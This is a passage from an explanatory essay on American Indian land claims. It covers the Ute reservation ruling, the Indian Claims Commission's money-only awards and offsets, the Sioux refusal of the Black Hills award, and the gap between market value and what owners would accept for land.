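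Courts and the department read this phrase to cover only land to which a tribe has compensable title, meaning the right to the proceeds of a sale. The Utes accepted this reading and argued that the 1880 act, under which they gave up their Colorado reservation, had promised them the proceeds from unallotted land in Utah too.

On July 31, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the Utes. The act promised proceeds only from land whose title the Utes had "released and conveyed to the United States." Katsas explained for the court that they could convey only what they owned, and that they had owned nothing outside Colorado since the treaty of 1868. It would also have been strange for Congress to charge them $1.25 an acre for the plots it allotted in Utah while giving them title to the rest for free.

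The tribe's other arguments failed too. President Arthur's order did not give the tribe compensable title, because a president could not grant it on his own. The tribe governs the reservation, but a tribe can have jurisdiction over land it does not own. Courts normally read ambiguous Indian treaties and statutes in the tribe's favor, but Katsas found no ambiguity here. He quoted an earlier Ute case in which the Supreme Court said it could not hold that the Indians owned the land "merely because they thought so." In September 2026 the full appeals court refused to rehear the case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Ute Tribe's 1.5M-Acre Land Fight* reported.

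Oddly, the Utes could now ask for this land back if Congress had promised them the money from selling it. Congress made no such promise, so the Secretary cannot return the land under the 1934 act, even though the government still holds it and the tribe has jurisdiction there. The Utes can still ask Congress to return it through a separate law.

A tribe with a land claim would have a well-funded opponent. In *Ute Indian Tribe v. United States Department of Interior* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Utah had joined the case because it stood to lose mineral royalties. The tribe has also long maintained that officials lied when they reported too little farmland in Colorado, in order to keep fertile land near the Gunnison River. The judge said that whether this was true did not matter to the case.

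### Does a right to payment restrain the government?

A government will probably take less land if it has to pay for it. In 1890 the Supreme Court said that a tribe with recognized title is entitled to "reasonable, certain and adequate provision" for payment before anyone disturbs its occupancy. If legislators had to find the money first, they might well choose another site or drop a project. Since 1980 they also cannot count on judges to presume that they acted in good faith.

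It is impossible to tell from court cases how often this has worked, because no one sues over a taking that never happened. But the cases do show several ways it can fail.

One reason a duty to pay may not deter Congress from taking land is that payment can come much later. The Sioux had recognized title to the Black Hills in 1877, but Congress took them anyway, and nobody who voted for the act was still alive when the compensation was awarded in 1980. If Congress had put $690,000 in a fund in 1877 at 5 percent compounded, the fund would have covered the whole award. That sum was about 4 percent of what the Hills were worth in 1877, and much less than the $6 million the government had offered for them two years earlier.

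The prospect of a large bill can also make the government less willing to recognize title. When Congress authorized the Alaskan timber sales in 1947, it said that nothing in its resolution should count as "recognizing or denying" the Indians' claims. The government similarly used the $9 billion estimate, which came too late to protect any land, to argue for a narrower right to payment.

The right to compensation restrains takers best when a community already has recognized title, can sue at once, and must be paid before it loses the land. Even then, Congress can take the land if it is willing to pay. Most of the land that tribes lost before 1946 had none of this protection in practice, because tribes could not sue unless Congress passed a special act. When Congress finally offered all tribes a hearing, it sent them to a commission that could award only money.

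## The Indian Claims Commission and money as the only remedy

Congress created the Indian Claims Commission in August 1946 to hear tribes' claims against the United States from before that date. By 1946, tribes had filed almost 200 cases in the ordinary claims court and won awards in only 29, according to the Commission's *Final Report* of 1978. The court had dismissed most of the others on technicalities.

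### Redress and closure

Some of the Commission's supporters wanted redress. The House committee behind the bill said it would right "a continuing wrong" to Indians and reward their wartime patriotism. President Truman promised to correct any mistakes the government had made. He meant mistakes it had made as a buyer, since he also said that the United States had bought more than 90 percent of its public land from tribes for about $800 million. If the government had paid too little, the obvious remedy was to pay the difference.

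Other supporters wanted to be rid of the claims. Henry Jackson, who chaired the House committee, complained in 1945 that Congress was "being harassed constantly by various pieces of legislation." John Collier, who ran the Bureau of Indian Affairs, thought the government would accept a new procedure only if the resulting decisions were final.

Wishart (2001), in *Belated Justice?*, connects the Commission to a harsher aim, "termination," which was the policy of closing reservations and ending the government's separate relationship with tribes. Its supporters believed that people stayed on tribal rolls in the hope of an award, and that once paid they would move to the cities and blend in. Wishart cites as evidence a remark in the *Final Report* about giving the Indian both "his due" and "his walking papers." That passage describes a 1961 debate about extending the Commission, so it is weaker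 evidence about 1946 than Wishart suggests. But Jackson's and Collier's remarks show that Congress meant from the start to close the claims, and by 1961 a Senate committee was saying that tribes would resist termination until the government settled with them.

Both groups could support the same procedure, in which each tribe got one hearing and a final answer.

### What a tribe could claim

Any tribe, band or "other identifiable group" of American Indians could sue, but individuals could not. They had five years to file, and the government could not object that a claim was too old. The act allowed five kinds of claim:

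- claims under the Constitution, federal laws, treaties or executive orders
- other claims that a tribe could have brought against an ordinary defendant
- claims that would follow if a court revised a treaty because of fraud, duress, mistake or an "unconscionable" price
- claims for land that the United States took without paying the compensation the tribe had agreed to
- claims based on "fair and honorable dealings" that no existing rule of law or equity recognized

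The claims about revised treaties and honorable dealings were new. The Court of Claims, which heard appeals from the Commission, defined an unconscionable price as one so low that it "shocks the conscience." In practice, a price below half the land's value met that standard. In 1955 the same court held that the act covered aboriginal title. A tribe could therefore win money for such land even though, under that year's *Tee-Hit-Ton* decision, the Constitution did not require the government to pay for taking it.

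The clause on honorable dealings might have let tribes bring claims about much more than prices. According to Wishart, few did, because their lawyers had no precedents for such claims and preferred familiar arguments about land values and mismanaged trust funds. The Aleuts of St. Paul Island in Alaska were an exception. The Commission dismissed their claim, but the Court of Claims revived it in 1973, and in 1978 the Commission awarded them $11.2 million for breach of fair and honorable dealings, so the remedy was money even when a moral claim succeeded.

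In *Sioux Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1985), Judge Yock gave one reason the Commission never awarded land. When Congress let tribes sue, it consented only to claims for money, because it wanted to compensate tribes while protecting the people who now held the land. Protecting current holders is a good reason to leave a settler's farm alone, but it does not explain why the Commission could not return forest or range that the government still owned. Congress kept the power to return such land for itself, and used it for Taos Pueblo.

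### Docket 74: title and value

The Sioux filed their claim in 1950, and the Commission later split it into one part about the Black Hills and another, still called Docket 74, about the land the Sioux had given up in the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868. *Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe v. United States* (Friedman, 1986) recounts that this land included large areas of what are now the Dakotas, Nebraska, Wyoming and Montana.

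The Sioux first had to prove title. A tribe without recognized title had to show that it alone had used a definable territory for a long time. Shared use usually defeated the claim, which put peoples who had let others hunt on their land at a disadvantage. Richard Yarborough, a commissioner who mapped the results, admitted that Indian title was entirely a creation of the American legal system. The Commission found in 1970 that the Sioux had held aboriginal title to the ceded land, and the Court of Claims agreed in 1974.

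The Commission then had to value the land as of the date it was lost, and in 1976 it set the 1869 value at $45,685,000. Such figures were very uncertain because each side hired its own appraisers. For land in Nebraska that the Pawnee ceded in 1857, the tribe's experts said $17.4 million, the government's said $2.4 million, and the Commission chose $4.9 million. Many tribes could not afford experts. Starting in 1964, the government lent them money at interest to hire some.

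In July 1978 the Commission made some adjustments and awarded the Sioux $43,949,700. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (1978) called this the largest award the Commission had yet made.

### What the offsets did to the award

An offset is a deduction for something the government has already given the tribe. One kind, "payments on the claim," is part of the price of the land, such as goods promised in a treaty of sale. The other, "gratuitous offsets," is money or property the government gave without any obligation. Before 1946 the Court of Claims sometimes deducted so many gifts that nothing remained of an award. The 1946 act removed about a quarter of the categories the government could deduct, and the Commission allowed less as time went on. In a 1957 case the government asked for $2 million in offsets, was granted $400,000, and lost that amount on rehearing.

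The Commission allowed the government no offsets in Docket 74. It read the 1868 agreement as a peace treaty, so the goods and services under it were in exchange for peace, not land. It also thought the government had acted too dishonorably from 1875 to 1877 to deserve any credit for gifts.

In 1980 the Court of Claims reversed both rulings. It decided that the treaty was largely a sale, and that the Commission should have considered the whole history of dealings between the two sides before refusing credit for gifts. The government then claimed offsets of $65 million, well over the award, so the Sioux would have received nothing if it had proved them all.

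Yock held that the government could try to prove payments on the claim. He rejected all gratuitous offsets because he found the government's dealings with the Sioux "egregious and unfair," according to the Justice Department's *Memorandum for the United States in Opposition*. He also allowed the government $2.7 million, or roughly 75 cents an acre, for more than 3.5 million acres it had given the Sioux by mistake in 1868. He expected the offsets to total no more than about $6 million.

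| Docket 74 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the land in 1869 | $45,685,000 |
| Commission's award in 1978, without offsets | $43,949,700 |
| Offsets the government later claimed | about $65 million |
| Settlement the lawyers negotiated, with $4.2 million in offsets | $39,749,700 |
| Final judgment | about $40 million |

In the end the Sioux lost about $4 million of the award, or 9 percent. Wishart cites an estimate that gratuitous offsets took about 2 percent of awards in 186 sampled dockets. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Yock had excluded gratuitous offsets from the Sioux case, but they suggest that offsets did more damage by prolonging cases than by shrinking awards. Docket 74 went on for about a decade after the Commission had set the sum.

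### A settlement the tribes did not want

After 1960 the Commission encouraged lawyers to settle, but the tribe had to approve the terms. Wishart considers this the only real opportunity Native Americans had to take part in the process, and the Sioux used it to reject a settlement.

Eight tribes had brought Docket 74 as a single plaintiff. When Yock ordered them to consider the $39.7 million settlement, Crow Creek and Santee accepted. Lower Brule, Oglala, Cheyenne River and Fort Peck refused because they wanted land. Rosebud and Standing Rock also refused. Fort Peck's council had accepted by 64 votes to 11 in February 1984 but reversed itself by 21 to 0 in June.

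Yock still entered the lawyers' settlement figure as the judgment. He wrote that he would not have let the four tribes withdraw even if they had filed a motion, because the remaining tribes would have shared the whole award and those that left could never have claimed any of it. All eight would have had to give up the money together. By then, the Oglala council had declared that the lawyer handling the case had no authority to represent the tribe in it.

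The appeals court overturned the judgment in 1986. Friedman held that a judge could not impose a settlement that the parties had rejected, and had to decide the offsets on evidence. The ruling protected the tribes' right to refuse a deal but gave them no way to trade the lawsuit for land. On remand, the Claims Court eventually entered a judgment of about $40 million. The Oglala and Rosebud tribes asked it to set the judgment aside, and they lost on appeal. In May 1989 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Oglala tribe's petition (*Oglala Sioux Tribe v. United States*, 1989).

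### After the judgment

A winning tribe still had to pay its lawyers, whose contracts needed the Interior Secretary's approval. The act capped their fee at 10 percent of the award. Congress then appropriated the money, and the Treasury held it until a distribution plan was approved.

A final decision also barred any further claim over the same matter. Missing the filing deadline had a similar effect. In 2009, a court dismissed the Oglala tribe's claim that an 1889 act breaking up the Great Sioux Reservation had never taken effect, because the tribe had not brought the claim within the five years that Congress allowed in 1946 (FindLaw, *Oglala Sioux Tribe v. US Army Corps of Eng'rs., No. 08-5133*, 2009). Congress can make exceptions, and in 1978 it let the Wichita and the Zuni file late.

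### $818 million and 93 cents an acre

When the Commission closed in September 1978, it had completed 546 of its 617 dockets, 342 with awards and 204 with dismissals. Because it often combined dockets, it made 274 awards, totaling $818,172,606.64.

The average award was therefore just under $3 million. Across all 546 completed dockets, including those that ended without an award, the average was $1.5 million. The smallest award was $245.80, which the Ponca won in 1965. The total is slightly too high because it includes the Docket 74 award before offsets were deducted. About $121 million of the total, including that award, was still under appeal or open to appeal.

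Sources disagree about how much work the Commission left unfinished. Wishart says it sent 68 dockets to the Court of Claims, while Yock cites a figure of 170 cases from a history of that court. The larger number probably includes dockets that the Commission had decided but transferred so the court could resolve remaining questions. In its last orders, the Commission transferred several dockets only so that the court could rule on lawyers' expenses.

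An average price per acre is harder to find. Dividing the $818 million by the nearly two billion acres that tribes ceded by treaty gives about 41 cents, but this is a poor measure because some awards were for mismanaged funds rather than land, and some of the land was never part of a successful claim.

Wishart's averages are better because they come from 149 dockets in which the Commission determined both what the government had paid and what the land had been worth. On average, the government had paid 9.4 cents an acre for land worth $1.02, so the tribes were due about 93 cents an acre before offsets and fees.

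That is 93 cents at the prices when the land changed hands, usually in the nineteenth century. Most awards carried no interest. A century of simple interest at 5 percent, the rate the Sioux got for the Black Hills, would have raised it to about $5.50.

### Who decides how to spend an award

For most of the Commission's life, Congress had to decide how each award would be used. Under the Indian Judgment Funds Act of 1973, the Interior Secretary now sends Congress a plan for the money, which can take effect without a separate statute. For Docket 74, the Bureau of Indian Affairs said in 1978 that it would also have to determine which modern Sioux tribes and groups were entitled to a share.

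A plan approved for the Yankton Sioux in 1975 is fairly typical. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, members received 80 percent of a $4.5 million award as per capita payments. The other 20 percent went to tribal programs, including land purchases, higher education and help for elderly and disabled members. The plan was the tribe's, but it needed federal approval, which a company would not have needed to spend a similar award.

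This arrangement limited self-government and gave members a reason to want the cash. Wishart reports that most members preferred per capita payments. Many lived far from the reservation and would have gained little from a new community center. Others doubted that federal officials or their own tribal governments would manage the money well. Members were often choosing between a small check and an account they didn't control, which weakens the complaint that tribes wasted their awards by dividing them.

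The checks were small. In 1969 the Yankton won another award, this one for $1.25 million. Lawyers, expert witnesses and the preparation of a tribal roll cost about $300,000. The tribe invested a quarter of what remained, and each member received $249. Wishart cites a rough estimate that per capita payments from the Commission's awards averaged less than $1,000.

Dividing an award also requires a list of members, and people can lose more than money through a mistake on the list. In 1961 the new Omaha roll left out about 200 people who had long belonged to the tribe. In 1971 the government used a roll from 1906 to divide more than $10 million among 8,200 Osage. According to Wishart, the roll was widely known to be fraudulent. It included people with no Osage ancestry and left out many whose ancestors were all Osage.

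The longest delays could come after everyone had agreed on the amount. The Sisseton and Wahpeton bands of Sioux settled claims to nearly 30 million acres in Minnesota, Iowa and South Dakota. They could not agree whether their relatives at Fort Peck should share the award, so the settlement left that decision to the Interior Secretary and Congress, according to a US Senate report. Congress appropriated the money in 1968 and authorized its distribution in 1972, minus legal fees and other costs listed in the United States Code's *Mississippi Sioux Tribes* (2006). Some descendants who did not belong to the tribes waited more than 30 years for their share. In 1998 Congress gave part of the fund to three tribes that had lobbied for it. The descendants' lawyer argued that Congress would never have done so if the Secretary had paid on time.

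### A fair hearing or a cheap release

The best defense of the Commission is that tribes won awards in more than 60 percent of its completed dockets, compared with about 15 percent of the cases they had filed earlier in the Court of Claims. Some used the money to support their local economies or to hire full-time lawyers, and the Indian Claims Commission credits the process with making tribes more aware of their legal rights. Without the Commission, most tribes would probably have had neither the land nor the money.

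The cases also produced a great deal of valuable research on where tribes had lived and how they had lost their land, but tribes had little control over it. The commissioners sat in Washington, and when John Vance, their chairman from 1968 to 1969, proposed holding hearings on reservations, his colleagues refused to support him. Wishart says the commissioners gave no weight to oral tradition and dismissed elders' speeches as irrelevant. The first Native American commissioner, Brantley Blue, took his seat in 1969, after 22 years of hearings. Anthropologists and historians wrote most of the evidence to answer a question about exclusive ownership that many of the peoples they described would not have asked.

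The Commission also gave some groups a kind of recognition. The Indians of California, many separate peoples, sued together as an "identifiable group" and won an award in 1964. Other groups could not prove that they qualified, and the Commission never heard their claims. Qualifying gave a group only the ability to sue, not a government-to-government relationship with the United States or authority over any territory.

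Critics answer that the United States bought clear title cheaply. They are right that 93 cents an acre without interest was a bargain. But American law already treated most of this land as belonging to the United States or to people who had acquired it from the government, so the awards did not transfer it. They did make it much harder for tribes to argue that the land was still theirs. Yock pointed out that a tribe cannot seek a better price for land it ceded while also maintaining that it never ceded the land.

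The government would probably have kept the land without paying anything more. For its $818 million, it ended most of the claims against it, including many that tribes had never filed. Ending those claims was worth more to the government than the per-acre price suggests, but tribes had little power to bargain over it. They could seek only money through the Commission, or let the deadline pass and lose the claim anyway. A tribe that won and still wanted its land could leave the award in the Treasury, but a court might still rule that its claim had ended.

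## The Sioux and other peoples who refused the money

Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux by statute on February 28, 1877. Only about a tenth of the adult Sioux men had signed the agreement that the statute enacted, although the Fort Laramie Treaty required three-fourths.

### How $17.1 million became $106 million

The Sioux refused an amount set by the U.S. Court of Claims in a July 1979 order, *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979). The court awarded them $17,553,484, made up of $17.1 million for the Hills, $3,484 for rights-of-way across the rest of the reservation, and $450,000 for gold that trespassers had removed before the taking. It added interest at 5 percent a year on everything except the gold, from the day of the taking until payment.

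The award carried simple interest, with each year's 5 percent calculated on the original sum alone. In the U.S. Claims Court's *Sioux Nation of Indians v. United States* (1979), the chief judge described the award as "including simple interest at 5 percent." Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, an introduction to the case for teachers and students, mistakenly calls this compound interest. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a Cherokee request for compound interest on an old judgment in 1926.

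Simple interest of $855,174 a year for 103 years and five months comes to $88.4 million. Adding the $17,553,484 gives $105,994,430.52, the total in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota's *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011).

Compound interest would have multiplied the original sum by 1.05¹⁰³, or about 152.

| Year | Owed with simple interest | Owed with compound interest |
|---|---|---|
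| 1877 | $17.1 million | $17.1 million |
| 1902 | $38.5 million | $57.9 million |
| 1927 | $59.9 million | $196 million |
| 1952 | $81.2 million | $664 million |
| 1980 | $105.2 million | $2.6 billion |

In 1902, when many of the people who had lost the Black Hills were still alive, the totals under simple and compound interest were less than $20 million apart. Most of the eventual difference built up while the Sioux were waiting for permission to sue or arguing about whether they could. Simple interest also made delay cheap for the government, adding less than 1 percent to the debt in the last year of the case.

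### The lawsuit to stop the payment

The Supreme Court upheld the award on June 30, 1980. On July 18 the Oglala Sioux sued to get the Black Hills back and asked for a temporary order to stop the government from paying them any of the money. The defendants included the United States, South Dakota and private landowners in the Hills, according to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Oglala Sioux Tribe of the Pine Ridge Indian Reservation v. United States* (1981).

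The Oglala mainly argued that Congress had taken the Black Hills for a private purpose, when the Fifth Amendment allows takings only for public use. If they were right, the taking was invalid at any price. No court decided the question. The district judge dismissed the suit, and the appeals court agreed that the act creating the Indian Claims Commission had made the Commission the only place to bring such a claim. The Oglala objected that Congress could not limit them to money for an unconstitutional taking. The appeals court rejected this in a footnote because it thought the act had given the tribe "an effective remedy." The tribe also lost a later suit against the Homestake Mining Company in the Eighth Circuit (*The Oglala Sioux Tribe of the Pine Ridge Indian Reservation*).

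The Oglala lost in court, but the money was not distributed to the tribes. Davies and Nauman both credit the tribe's lawyer, Mario Gonzalez, with stopping the payment in 1980. The appeals court mentioned his request for a temporary order, but not whether a judge granted it. The more lasting obstacle is probably the Indian Judgment Funds Act of 1973, which requires the tribes' input on any distribution plan. All eight tribes that share the award have passed resolutions against any distribution. The lawyers who won the case did get paid, and Davies puts their share at $10 million.

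With the courts closed to them, the tribes needed Congress to act. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey introduced a bill to return the federally owned parts of the Black Hills. It gained cosponsors but never passed either house. Two of the eight tribes eventually withdrew their support, and Bradley wrote in his memoir that he never found out why.

President Obama later offered to discuss the claim if the tribes first agreed on a proposal. According to Red Lodge in *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*, he also said he would not support forcing the money on anyone. Because all the tribes had to agree, any one of them could block a proposal, and the talks did not produce a law.

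The latest attempt is the bill that all nine South Dakota tribes backed in 2026. These are not quite the same tribes that share the award, since two of those eight are in Nebraska and Montana. Rooney (2026) reported in *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* that the bill has been in development since 2020. It could return roughly 1.2 million acres, according to Native News Online, or about a sixth of what Congress took. The draft leaves out private land, and Landback, a campaign for the return of Indigenous land, says it would not settle the tribes' treaty claims. The unclaimed award would therefore remain if the bill passed.

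### Members who wanted to be paid

Nineteen members of eight Sioux tribes sued the Interior Department in 2009 to make it divide the money among individuals. They hoped to represent everyone entitled to a share. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe joined the case to oppose them, fearing that if anyone took the money, the tribes would have less chance of getting the land.

Judge Lawrence Piersol dismissed the suit in August 2011. He held that the award belonged to the tribes as political bodies and that no individual had a right to a share of it. The case also could not proceed without the tribes, which had not waived their immunity from being sued. Piersol called it understandable that the plaintiffs wanted their money "before they pass on," but he considered their dispute with their own governments "an internal tribal matter" in which federal courts could not intrude. The tribes could still decide to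 accept the money.

Tribal self-government is strong enough that a council can decline a fortune on behalf of people who want it, and a federal judge will respect the decision.

The people who want the money may be very poor. In 2011 the journalists Fritz and Sreenivasan reported from the Pine Ridge Reservation that the average income there was $8,000 a year, unemployment was above 80 percent, and men lived to 48 on average. Ross Swimmer, who had overseen the trust account for the Interior Department, told them that $1 billion shared among 100,000 Sioux would come to about $10,000 each. The 1973 act sets aside at least a fifth of an award for tribal needs, which would leave each person at most about $8,000, the average yearly income at Pine Ridge.

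Leaders answer that the money would soon be gone. Lionel Bordeaux, the president of a tribal university at Rosebud, predicted in PBS NewsHour's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) that people would be broke within two weeks. That may be true for many of them, but it is an objection to dividing the money among individuals. The tribes could ask for a plan that keeps it together. A permanent fund of $1 billion earning 4 percent a year would yield $40 million annually for schools or clinics, so the fear of quick spending can't be the main reason to refuse.

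### The secret balance

The tribes do not publish the balance of the account, so all public figures are estimates:

- Piersol cited a 2009 book that put it above $650 million.
- PBS NewsHour reported $1.3 billion in 2011.
- Davies wrote in 2019 that it was approaching $2 billion, counting the separate award for land ceded in 1868.
- Nauman mentioned speculation in 2025 that it was over $1 billion.
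- Teaching American History says it is more than $2 billion.

Some of these totals include the 1868 award and others may not, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Even the lower ones show how much compounding matters. The debt accrued simple interest for a century, but the trust account reinvests its earnings. To grow to $1 billion in 30 years, as Swimmer suggested, the award would have had to earn nearly 8 percent a year. At the old simple interest, it would have reached only about $132 million.

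In early 2025 a CNN reporter, Casey Tolan, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the Interior Department for the latest balance. The department notified the Oglala in February, and in March the tribe asked it to keep the figure confidential. The tribe feared pressure from members for payments and harder bargaining from business partners who thought it was rich. Its president, Frank Star Comes Out, suspected that the request was an underhanded way to make the tribe implicitly accept the award.

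The tribe claims an owner's privacy over money it says it never accepted, which is slightly awkward. But the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information, so the argument was sensible whether or not the tribe ever wants the money.

### The Western Shoshone and Taos Pueblo

The Sioux leaders' position assumes that a people who do not accept the money have not sold their land. The Western Shoshone, whose homeland covers much of Nevada, made a similar assumption and lost in court.

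The Indian Claims Commission awarded the Western Shoshone about $26 million for their land. The government put the money in a Treasury account for them, but they would not cooperate on a plan to distribute it. The government had also sued two Western Shoshone sisters, Mary and Carrie Dann, for grazing livestock on federal land without a permit. The sisters replied that the land still belonged to their people, who had received no payment for it.

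In *United States v. Dann* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Western Shoshone had been paid when the money reached the Treasury account. The United States owed the money, but as the tribe's trustee it could also receive it on the tribe's behalf. It could therefore pay the Shoshone by moving money between its own accounts, whether they agreed or not.

In 2004 Congress passed the Western Shoshone Claims Distribution Act. The Timbisha Shoshone Tribe challenged it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Timbisha Shoshone Tribe v. Salazar*, arguing that the act was itself an unconstitutional taking of tribal property.

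The reasoning in *Dann* probably applies to the Sioux too. Piersol noted that nobody in his case had shown that Congress had appropriated the money, but Swimmer described managing it for years. If the award is in a Treasury account for the Sioux, American law likely treats them as already paid. Congress could also order a distribution over their objections, as it did with the Western Shoshone. The eight tribes' resolutions protect the account only as long as Congress respects them.

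Taos Pueblo in New Mexico had more success. In 1906 the government put Blue Lake, where the Pueblo's people worship, into what became the Carson National Forest. The Pueblo turned down money for the lake and kept asking for its return. In 1970 President Nixon signed a law giving back nearly 50,000 acres, including the lake.

Both peoples refused money, so refusal alone cannot explain why only Taos got its land back. Taos had the advantage of being one community with one government, so its claim could not be delayed until several tribes agreed, as a claim by the eight Sioux tribes could. It also wanted a fairly small area of national forest, which the government could return without affecting anyone's house. The Sioux are asking for about 25 times as much land, in a region full of towns, mines and tourist attractions.

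Taos Pueblo may still have needed to refuse the money. If it had accepted payment for Blue Lake, opponents could have said it was asking Congress to pay twice.

### What the refusal proves

Sioux leaders often say the Black Hills have no price because they are the spiritual center of the Sioux people, but the same leaders also argue about the price. Bordeaux called the award a pittance, and others complain that it is a fraction of what the gold, timber and minerals were worth. In 1875, Sioux leaders asked for at least $70 million. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1917 history in which a Sioux treaty association was planning to seek "additional reimbursements" for the Hills, and some people thought the government owed about $9 million.

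These facts are consistent with what the leaders said. Someone can think a place is priceless and also notice that an offer is insulting, and the demand for $70 million may have been a way of saying no. But refusing one sum shows only that this sum was not enough, which is why researchers vary the offer in experiments on sacred values.

The refusal has also cost the tribes less than it seems, because the money is still growing in an account held for them. A council that refuses it this year can accept it in ten years and probably collect more. If refusing the award meant giving it up forever, 46 years of refusal would be much better evidence that the tribes would not accept any price. Individual members lose more by waiting, because anyone who dies before the tribes accept gets nothing.

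The evidence better supports another reason, that accepting the money would turn a theft into a sale. Theresa Two Bulls, a former Oglala president, said that if the Sioux took it, the government would no longer owe them anything under the treaty. "We're poor now, we'll be poorer then," she said. Piersol thought the payment the 19 members wanted would at least weaken the tribes' claims to the land and might end them.

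The Sioux have good reason to be careful about what they agree to. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the government's lawyer, Louis Claiborne, pointed out that if three-quarters of the men had signed the 1876 agreement, no court would have called it a taking, however much duress they were under. The Sioux might have received the difference between a fair price and what they got, but no interest. The interest, about $88 million of the award, depended on most of the men not having signed.

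After *Dann*, accepting the money would probably make little legal difference, but it could matter a great deal in Congress, where opponents of returning the land could then say that the tribes took a billion dollars for it.

This reading also explains a 2011 proposal by Edward Charging Elk, a member of the Rosebud tribe. He suggested that the government return 1.3 million acres, relabel the trust money as back rent, and pay about $7 million a year in future rent. The sum in the account would stay the same. The new label would not help if the Sioux objected to any payment connected with sacred land, but it solves the problem if they object to selling the land, because a tenant who pays rent admits that somebody else owns it. Gonzalez also hoped for a settlement that combined shared ownership of more than a million acres with financial compensation. At least some of the people who refuse the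 award would apparently take money for the use of the Hills if they could keep their claim to own them.

Refusal may also help with bargaining. Bradley's bill, Obama's offer and the current draft all came while the money was unclaimed, and an unsettled grievance gives politicians a good reason to keep talking. But the government is under little pressure. It has the land, and the Treasury may be borrowing back much of the money it paid, since Swimmer said that tribal money has to go into government securities or something equally safe.

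Davies disputes the claim that the Sioux always wanted their land. He says the tribes hired Arthur Lazarus, their lead lawyer, to get money, and he got it. Davies also says that many people who now call the Black Hills sacred were eager in 1980 for a payment of about $500. If he is right, Gonzalez is wrong to say that the tribes have held the same position since 1877.

The lawyers' contracts are weak evidence, though, because the Claims Commission could award only money. Hiring a lawyer to bring a claim there doesn't show what the tribes would have chosen if they could have sued for land. The Oglala also maintained that the Sioux Nation's lawyers had no authority from the tribe to appeal. Davies is more convincing about the timing. One tribe and a young lawyer acted within weeks of the decision without asking the other tribes, which later came to agree with them. People can sincerely change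 their minds when they learn that they don't have to accept the money, but a view that spread after 1980 can't show what the Sioux wanted before then.

The councils may also be imposing the refusal on members who would rather have the money. Nineteen plaintiffs out of perhaps 100,000 people don't prove this. Neither do the polls that Fritz and Sreenivasan mentioned without giving figures, in which younger Sioux were more willing to accept. But the resolutions don't disprove it, because they record only the councils' votes. A secret ballot of all adult members would be much better evidence, especially if it offered a permanent fund as an alternative to individual payments. If most members voted to take the money, the councils could still legally refuse it, but nobody could then cite the refusal as proof of what the Sioux people value.

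### Access to the Hills

Refusing the award has kept the money undivided and given the tribes a shared cause, but it has not given them any authority in the Hills or income from the land. Tourism there contributes to an industry that brings South Dakota more than $2 billion of economic activity a year. The state also has 8,800 active mining claims, according to Landback, and refusing the money does not let the tribes veto new ones.

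Many Lakota, as the western Sioux call themselves, also find it hard to visit the area. Julie Garreau told Fortune (2024) that her community had to drive five hours round trip and that summer lodging was extremely expensive. The nonprofit she runs bought about 40 acres there so that Lakota people could get back to their sacred places, paying the market price for land in a region that Lakota leaders say was never for sale. It bought when it did partly because land values were rising quickly.

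On March 21, 2026, tribal leaders and Forest Service officials hiked up Black Elk Peak and signed an agreement to look after more than 13,000 acres of forest together (Bull, 2026). The area is about 0.2 percent of the land Congress took in 1877 and is still part of a national forest.

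## What a market price leaves out

Economists often say that an owner who gets full compensation is no worse off for losing the property. This is nearly true by definition, because by "full" they mean enough to leave the owner as satisfied as before. American courts normally award market value instead, which can be far less. Some owners may also suffer losses that no amount of money could make up for.

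### Four prices for one homestead

Imagine a family that has farmed the same 160 acres for four generations, on a site where a utility wants to build a reservoir. The farm has at least four prices:

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $400,000 | What an ordinary buyer would pay |
| Cost of equal land elsewhere | $550,000 | A similar farm, plus the move and new barns |
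| Least the family would accept | $1.2 million | Everything the farm means to this family |
| Value to the taker | $5 million | What the utility saves by not using its next-best site |

An American court would normally award the owner $400,000 and ignore the taker's $5 million gain, because courts base compensation on the owner's loss.

A market price usually leaves out the cost of a replacement. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the federal government condemned three nonprofit summer camps that a Lutheran organization ran along the Delaware River. The government put their market value at $485,400. The owner wanted about $5.8 million to build equivalent camps, which would have had to meet regulations that did not apply to the old ones. The Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled only to market value.

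The lowest price the family would accept is higher than the market price, partly because people who would take $400,000 for such a farm have often sold already. The family may also care about things that add nothing to the market price, such as a grandparent's grave or neighbors who might leave too.

If the utility had to bargain, any price between $1.2 million and $5 million would leave both sides better off. Condemnation leaves the family $800,000 short of its minimum. If that minimum were $6 million, the reservoir would cost the family more than it saves the utility, and a negotiation would end without a sale. The utility would still condemn the farm, because it would have to pay only $400,000.

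Courts have a good reason to use market value, even when it is a poor measure of the loss. It is the easiest figure to prove, because anyone can look up what similar farms sold for. There is no such check on the lowest price the family would accept, just as the town had none at Guidacres.

### When no sum is enough

Willingness to accept is the least an owner would take to give something up. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get or keep it. The two are often about equal for cheap things that people can easily replace.

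Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and found that the owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell their mugs as the others would pay for one. Plott and Zeiler later made this gap disappear by giving people practice and clearer instructions, so it may be partly a product of the experiment. There are better reasons to expect people to want more for their homeland than others would pay for it.

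The amount a family would pay to keep its land is limited by its spending power, so it can understate how much the land matters to the family. Suppose each doubling of a family's income adds the same amount to its well-being, and its land adds as much as two doublings. With an income of $20,000 a year, the family would need $80,000 to be as well off without the land, so it would accept no less than an extra $60,000 a year. If it had to pay to keep the land, it would pay at most $15,000 a year, leaving $5,000 to live on. If the land added as much as five doublings, the family's minimum would rise to $620,000 a year, but the most it would pay would rise only to $19,375.

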